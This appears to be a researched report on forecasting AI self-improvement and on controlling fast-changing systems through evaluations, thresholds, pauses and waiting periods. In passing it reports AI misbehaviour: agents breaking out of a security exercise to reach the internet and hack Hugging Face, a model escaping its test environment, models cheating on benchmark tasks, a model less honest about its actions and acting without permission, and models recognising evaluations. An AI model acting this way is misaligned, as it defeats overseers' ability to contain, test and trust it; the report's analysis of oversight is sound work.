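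Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites Rice's theorem as one of several related limits. Another is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the quickest way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. Yampolskiy's own proof uses neither. He supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

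This is the Deep Blue argument in general form, and it has the same limits. It shows that no unaided person could predict *all* of the system's decisions, but many individual decisions might be easy to predict, such as a chess move when only one is legal. The proof also equates predicting decisions with being intelligent, but someone who runs a copy of the system and reads the answers can predict it without being any smarter. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

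Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This seems too strong. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could ensure that it made only legal ones. A restriction on what a system can do may hold whichever action the system selects. Such restrictions are much harder to write for an open environment, where nobody can list the possible actions, but that is a practical difficulty and does not follow from his proof.

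Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" can also be useful, as long as its definite answers are always right. Developers can then use only the programs that pass, and can write programs in a style that makes them more likely to pass.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited time and memory. If a program must stop within an hour, we can find out what it does with a given input by running it for an hour. A frozen language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so its response to a given prompt is always decidable. But checking every case soon becomes impossible in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

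The usual compromise is therefore to test a sample of cases, which can give good statistical evidence about a frozen model in a familiar setting. The evidence is weaker for a self-improving system because the tested version is soon replaced, and in an open environment the new version may meet situations unlike any in the sample. Both problems are independent of Rice's theorem.

### Regular totals

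The best reply to all these arguments is that a total can be regular when its parts are not. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a litre of air, but the pressure is steady because it averages over about 2.5 × 10²² of them. Random variations in a total of N independent parts, relative to the total, shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which for the air is less than one part in a hundred billion. Yampolskiy cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that simplified models can predict the large-scale behaviour of some computationally irreducible processes by leaving out the small details.

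AI research has regular totals too. One is the *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's average prediction error L to the computing power C used to train it:

L = a·C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the error by about 11%. Developers have used such formulas to predict the error of a large model before training it, although nobody can predict each of its billions of weights.

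The nearly straight rise of the capabilities index is another example. Few people could have listed the inventions behind it in advance, but extending the line would have predicted their combined effect fairly well. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of forecast, because it predicts how much progress there will be without specifying what will be invented.

### When the source of the regularity changes

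Popper distinguished scientific laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which describe what has happened in one particular history. A trend can change or reverse when the conditions that produced it change, so we need to explain it before we can rely on it to continue. He argued that we can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. A self-improving system in an open environment is not isolated, and it is not stationary because it keeps changing itself.

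A scaling law is closer to Popper's idea of a law, because it has the form "if we train with this much computing power, the error will be about this much". It gives no date for reaching that error, and it holds for a particular kind of model, data and training method. The constants may change once researchers or AI systems find a better method. The rise of the capabilities index is a trend in the full sense. It continued while companies rapidly increased staff and computing power, and it could slow if they stopped.

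The trend has already changed once, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. A straight-line forecast would have missed that change. Such forecasts would have worked again soon afterwards, because progress then followed a steeper but fairly steady line. People were still doing nearly all of the research at that point, and automating it would be a larger change than the arrival of reasoning models.

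One reason a trend from the human period might fail during automation is that automation has a small effect at first and a large one later. Suppose AI systems work ten times as fast as people and the tasks must be done one after another. Reducing the human share from 100% to 90% speeds up the whole by only 10%, which would be hard to see in rough data. Reducing it from 20% to 10% speeds up the whole by a further 47%. Years of data from the early period could fit a straight line very well and give little warning of the later speedup. The phase of rising growth rates that Ord expects in a future explosion would be a change of this sort.

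The other reason is that averaging removes less of the variation when the parts are alike. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 contributions, each of which typically varies by as much as its average size. If they are independent, the total varies by about 10%. But if the contributors are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they will tend to succeed and fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two contributions, the total varies by about 55%, and even 10,000 contributions would hardly reduce this. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but in the experiment on automated repair, nearly all the methods that agents proposed against flattery used the same basic approach. Progress could therefore become less regular as AI systems take over the research, even if many more of them are working on it.

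Regular trends in the totals are good evidence for forecasts over periods in which people, methods and investment change gradually, but they are little help in predicting what happens once AI systems do most of the research, because no data from that period exist yet.

### What more data would settle

| Kind of uncertainty | What more data could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured quantity | Remove most of it, if companies measure and publish the figures | Changes in the quantity after the measurement |
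| Disputed equation | Rule out equations that fit badly over the observed range | Equations that agree so far and diverge later |
| Small differences that grow | Extend the forecast, and correct it as events unfold | Distant outcomes, and cases close to a borderline |
| Limit of principle | Improve forecasts of totals and of likely strategies | The content of new discoveries, and a perfect checker for all programs |

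The second row includes its own limit, since no measurement over a finite period can show whether growth will explode. Ord suggests also checking whether returns are rising or falling and how much further the generation time could shrink. Such evidence can make one equation more plausible than another. The choice between them may matter little for a forecast of the next year or two.

Where small differences grow, data collected during the process reduce uncertainty more than data collected before it. In the coding example with inheritance, the long-run share of shortcuts is at first equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If developers examine the first 100 changes and find 50 shortcuts, the long-run share then has a 95% chance of lying between about 40% and 60%. But they can learn this only if they can tell shortcuts from real repairs, and the pass rate does not distinguish the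 two.

Researchers can repeat small experiments many times to learn how much the results vary, but the first fully automated research programme at the scale of a leading company will have no earlier runs to compare it with. Forecasts about it will have to rely on smaller experiments and on data from when people did more of the work, and nobody can check beforehand how well either will apply to it.

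## Forecasting when the rate may change

Even before automation changes the trends in AI progress, a forecast depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster extrapolates from. Reliable measurements are also becoming scarcer, because the best models now solve most of the tasks in the tests.

### How much the choice of trend matters

In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". If the horizon doubles every d days, its length after t more days is

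H(t) = 16 × 2^(t/d) hours

Analysts have published several values for d. The table uses four of them to extend METR's figure by one year.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon in May 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's whole series, from 2019 | 58 hours | 1.5 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 110 hours | 2.8 |
| About 4 months | Analyses from spring 2026 | 128 hours | 3.2 |
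| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 275 hours | 6.9 |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, and all four are minimum values because the starting figure is one.

The 196-, 131- and 89-day figures come from January, when METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It did not re-estimate those of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the early part of the long trend relies on older estimates. The 89-day trend avoids that problem but covers few models. In March, METR corrected an error. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and would make the recent trends a little slower. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months, from May, uses METR's 80% horizons rather than the 50% horizons.

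The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the average time that successful people needed for a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that would move the date of any milestone by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate progress.

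The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be much harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, which may account for some of the speed of the trends that start in 2023 and 2024.

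A forecast is more useful if it explains why a trend is fast, because the explanation can also indicate when the trend will end. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

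### Too few long tasks

METR finds the 50% point by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. This works well if there are plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point lies near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had used until then.

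Suppose a model solves six of the ten longest tasks in a test, each 16 hours long, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by 1.5. Its odds are 1.5 to 1 at 16 hours, so they fall to 1 to 1 at 32 hours, which is the estimated horizon. But with only ten tasks, chance typically changes the success rate by about 15 percentage points. A rate of 45% would give a horizon of 11 hours, and a rate of 75% would give 105 hours.

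Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. METR runs each task six times, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. New long tasks are expensive to create because METR usually pays skilled people to complete them.

Cheating by models makes the estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest. If the doubling time is four months, that difference equals roughly a year and a half of progress.

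METR updated its tasks on 20 November, adding some that it estimates would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks extend the range of the measurements, but one horizon figure cannot represent both the abilities that are improving exponentially and the work that needs judgment.

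Another of METR's methods, which compared how long developers took to finish tasks with and without AI, has become less reliable as AI use has spread. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer clearly measures productivity.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating it. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert still expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so high benchmark scores are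 only weak evidence that 2050 is too late.

AI researchers made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.7.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. When the group graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026, it found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that by November the speed-up from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. In August,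 the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the fastest version of their model.

These two assessments used different measures, so they can both be right. Naam uses a third measure, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete reliably, and finds that the scenario greatly overestimated it. AI could be speeding up research sooner than the scenario predicted while being worse than predicted at working alone.

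After METR's report, the group revised its forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. In August the group's most optimistic forecaster about speed, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They compared several methods:

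| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the levels of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

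This is less agreement than it seems, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimates for Anthropic. An error in either could shift several dates together. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can lead to very different dates.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have instead moved later. In July 2026, its users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032, both later than they had expected in early 2025. A forecast date can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about progress. If someone gives an event the same 13% chance every year, their median date is about five years away. After a year in which the event does not happen, the median is still about five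 years away, so the forecast date has moved back by a year.

### Why the same data convince both sides

Researchers disagree about automated research partly because they expect different obstacles. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that coding assistants would gradually become independent developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

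Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Company researchers see new models early, but their employers benefit from optimism and tend to attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics told the interviewers that their profession rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion could harm their reputations. The sample cannot show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues did not choose it at random and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

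The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. Coding ability came up most often, and several people mentioned METR's time horizon. One person thought researchers could put automated research "on a calendar" if the trend continued, and suggested a 40-hour horizon as a milestone. METR could not have confirmed that milestone even with the larger set of tasks it introduced in January 2026, because that set's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

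*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were using different models of research, often without realising it. Some expected AI to take over more and more tasks, with each gain helping to remove the remaining bottlenecks. Others expected the returns to fade even as automation spread, or a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit the whole process. Still others thought progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do.

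These models let each side explain away unwelcome results. When AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automated more tasks, people who expected fast progress thought those gains would help automate the rest. Those who expected slow progress replied that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so progress would stop at the harder ones. Toner and colleagues therefore concluded that new data might not settle the dispute before an intelligence explosion began.

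Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if progress is fast) / (chance of the result if progress is slow)

Even an impressive result is weak evidence for the fast view over the slow view if it was likely under both. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and higher coding scores next year have a 95% chance under the fast view and a 90% chance under the slow view. Seeing higher scores would raise their probability for the fast view only from 50% to 51%. If the chances were 70% and 20%, it would rise to 78%.

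OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a result that each side could claim as support. From March to October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight hours. An S-shaped curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives these rough horizons:

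| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew on real work almost as fast as METR's horizon grew on benchmarks, which can be cited as evidence for fast progress. But the 80% horizon barely changed, and success rates varied widely between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Someone who expects slow progress can cite both findings. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they lie far below the range of the data, although the October value agrees with Naam's estimate.

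### Stating the measure and the model

Forecasters should state what they are measuring because, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026), AI ability has no natural unit. A prediction that "AI will improve exponentially" is therefore almost impossible to check, whereas it is easy to check whether agents have reached a stated success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by a stated date.

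The measure should also relate to the outcome that matters. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project once called METR's benchmark the best available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs". By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) saw "huge weaknesses" in this approach, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives programmers. They subtract 1 from it before calculating a doubling time, because a speed-up of 1 means no effect. Successive doublings would therefore take a speed-up of 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but companies' figures for it often depend on what staff report.

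Forecasters should also give probabilities to different growth models instead of choosing one. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 16-hour horizon that is doubling every 120 days. They give a 70% chance that the doubling time stays the same, and a 30% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast is then a mixture of the two models:

| Years ahead | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Median of the mixture | Mean of the mixture |
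|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 hours | 174 hours | 132 hours | 144 hours |
| 2 | 1,085 hours | 7,600 hours | 1,085 hours | 3,050 hours |
| 3 | 8,900 hours | 146 million hours | 8,900 hours | 44 million hours |

The outcome is equally likely to be above or below the median, which here follows the steady model because that model has more than half the probability. The mean also depends on how large the outcomes are, so the accelerating model soon dominates it. After two years the mean is nearly three times the median, and neither model predicts a value near it. By the third year, the accelerating model predicts an absurdly long period of human work, and it would surely have failed before then.

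The median can also change abruptly. If the forecaster raised the probability of acceleration from 49% to 51%, the two-year median would jump from 1,085 to 7,600 hours, while the mean would rise by only about 130 hours. A realistic forecast would include uncertainty within each model, which would make the change more gradual. Even so, a large change in a headline forecast may reflect a small change in opinion, so forecasters should publish the probabilities they give to each model.

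The choice of model can affect forecasts of when a milestone will be reached less than forecasts of the level reached by a given date. The accelerating model reaches a 2,000-hour horizon, about a year of human work, after 20 months, and the steady model after 27. These dates are seven months apart, even though the models' forecasts of the horizon at three years differ by a factor of 16,000.

### Stating the conditions and the tests

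Many forecasts about self-improvement depend on a condition that readers can easily miss. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 60% without one and 15% with one. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%. Two forecasters who shared these views would seem to disagree if one quoted the 60% estimate, which assumes no slowdown, and the other quoted the overall 46.5%.

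In the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year "if acceleration compounds". Because she states this condition, readers can debate separately whether acceleration will compound and what would follow if it did.

Naming an indicator in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Anthropic set its threshold of a doubling caused by AI before METR published its findings. The company later wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. A threshold that depends on judging what caused a change still leaves room for dispute, but much less than having no threshold.

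The OpenAI data allow a more precise test. If the 80% horizon on research tasks is now about 16 minutes, it should reach about 25 minutes by October 2027 at its recent pace. If the 80% horizon instead starts to grow as fast as the 50% horizon did, it should be near 85 minutes by then. People on both sides could write down their probabilities for these outcomes now. OpenAI would have to keep the mix of tasks the same, because giving agents easier work could also raise the horizon.

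Other indicators could show whether the trend depends on one kind of test. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, which have not yet had their later training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. This measure does not require ever longer tasks, but it could miss gains from reinforcement learning and better harnesses.

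Asking researchers what they would give up for AI may be more informative than asking how much faster it makes them. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would trade 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade is hypothetical, but companies could ask the same question every few months and compare the answers with how quickly their models improve.

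## Keeping control of systems that change quickly

Developers control an AI system partly by testing it before they rely on it. If the system improves faster than they expect, it may have changed by the time they get the results. Most proposals for slowing or supervising AI research try to address this delay.

### The argument from evaluation delay

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

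1. A safety finding applies to the version that the evaluators tested.
2. Testing takes time.
3. New versions can arrive before the tests of the previous one finish.
4. Therefore the system in use may always be partly unexamined.

Suppose a full evaluation takes eight weeks, and a company begins both evaluating and using a version on the day it is ready.

| Generation time | Time each version is in use without a result | Share of the time |
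|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 8 weeks | 31% |
| 13 weeks | 8 weeks | 62% |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 100% |

If a company replaces its system every six weeks and each evaluation takes eight weeks, every result describes a version that the company replaced two weeks earlier. Even this assumes there are enough evaluators to test more than one version at a time. A single team that always moved on to the newest version would finish three evaluations in 24 weeks, while four versions appeared, so a quarter of the versions would never be tested.

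Real reviews take at least this long. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and training dates reported in The Indian Express suggest that the company's best internal model changed at least once in that time. METR did see scores for the new models, but its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models as of 15 July and came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered a period that ended on 16 March and came out nine weeks after that date. The companies may have learned the main results sooner than the public.

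The first premise is too strong, because a test of one version is usually some evidence about the next, though how much depends on what has changed. In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without the user's permission. Good results for GPT-6 Astra would have given false reassurance about GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that important abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

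The amount of change during a test matters more than the number of versions. If a company doubles its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, an 8-week test misses as much change as a 16-week test did before.

### Knowing what to test for

Faster testing would not catch faults that nobody looks for, and such faults are more likely when the direction of improvement is uncertain. Chan and colleagues give an example from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents each had a security exercise to do in isolation. OpenAI wrongly treated the exercise as a closed environment. Agents from the group worked together, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

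A test can also mislead evaluators if the system recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report mentions that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Behaviour in the test would then be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, even for the version that the evaluators examined.

Chan and colleagues warn that as researchers do less of the research themselves, they could also lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. A reviewer who has not trained a model for years may not notice that an experiment left out an important comparison. This is a prediction, since people still direct most AI research. If it came true, the delay would grow just as new versions began to arrive faster.

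OpenAI's leaders have said they want people to stay involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported in June 2026 that they expected AI to do a significant part of the company's research by March 2028 "in tandem" with its staff. They described deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people. That role would keep people in charge of the goals, but it would not give them practice in checking results.

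### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system at which a company says it will add safeguards. It works only if the company can tell when the system has reached that level and has the safeguards ready.

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes risk reports every three to six months, a published list of safety goals, and approval by executives and the board for large advances. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because the company can change it at any time. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei,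 Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made anyway, such as delaying its Mythos model.

The threshold for automated research shows how quickly such a judgment can change. In August, Anthropic said AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. Less than three months later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because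 the earlier one was only about that model. Acting on expected progress gives more time to prepare than waiting for a measurement, but it makes the judgment depend on a forecast.

OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds on its models' perplexity. According to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore take effect too late for the models that reason best.

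### Pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the slowdown to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* adds a second reason: early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and extend its monitoring. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

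In September, an agent in a training exercise got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网 reports that the incident exposed users' images, and that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

Both pauses followed incidents. A company that relies on pausing after incidents doesn't need to forecast its own progress, but its first serious failure must be noticeable and small enough to recover from. Anthropic recently delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He said it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic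 also paused the general release of new frontier models.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that the agreement would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

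*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. The proposed speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety work.

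Sixty days is just long enough for the eight-week evaluation in the earlier example, so a company could finish testing a model before the model began to influence its successors. Fourteen days covers only a quarter of that evaluation.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were modest because research continued with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the model is roughly right, his waiting period would provide about four months.

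In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a similar objection to the 14-day rule. Even if there were six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and dangerous capability levels, which he considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. He thinks AI companies should stop rather than slow down, and compares them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

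Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the wait or the training delay. Only Anthropic knows the original start date, decides when the safety work is good enough, and draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. That line is hard to draw because a better way to find a model's mistakes may also make the model more capable.

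### Limits on growth

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period, which would restrict the rate directly instead of one step in the loop. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a related cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The industry would raise the cap as it became more confident in its safety methods. 凤凰网 notes that they did not explain who would enforce the cap.

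Any such limit needs a measure that captures the gains that matter. A cap on a benchmark index would not stop a system from becoming much better at something the benchmarks leave out. Developers also learn a model's full abilities only after training it, so to stay within the limit they would have to predict the result or pause training to test the model. Both are possible, and scaling laws already help developers predict a model's average error, but specific dangerous skills are harder to predict.

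### Evaluators and reporting duties

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can start testing a model before it is finished and examine models the company uses but never releases. In the METR pilot, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public release. An evaluator with full access could also check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait.

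Embedded evaluation depends on what the evaluators can see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Evaluators might also be reluctant to criticise a company that can withdraw their access. Chan and colleagues compare them to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at power plants, but those inspectors have legal authority.

American AI companies have so far made mostly voluntary promises. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early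 2027.

Chan and colleagues would require companies to tell governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Companies would also have to report incidents with internal models and explain how they decide to use those models more widely. Existing laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. The reported figures would help settle several disputes about self-improvement, but they would help control AI systems only if somebody could act on them in time.

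Much of what is needed to control fast-changing systems does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules described the plan to override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the definitions of thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies.

### Using AI to check AI

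AI systems could shorten evaluations. Suppose two weeks of an eight-week evaluation require human judgment and AI does the rest almost instantly. If a new version replaces the old one every six weeks, each version would then be in use unevaluated for two weeks instead of all six.

Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the system was looking for a known type of fault.

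Unknown faults are harder to catch, partly because the checking system may share the model's mistakes, as Anthropic's new monitor would have done in the Mythos 5 incident. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. Automated checks are therefore useful for repeating familiar tests quickly, but people still need to work out which new tests to add.

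### The case against slowing down

Delay has drawbacks even if it makes AI safer. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, and a delay would harm anyone who dies waiting for such a cure. Amodei, who moved from biology to AI hoping to cure diseases, cites the benefits as one reason to reject a complete pause. He also believes that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

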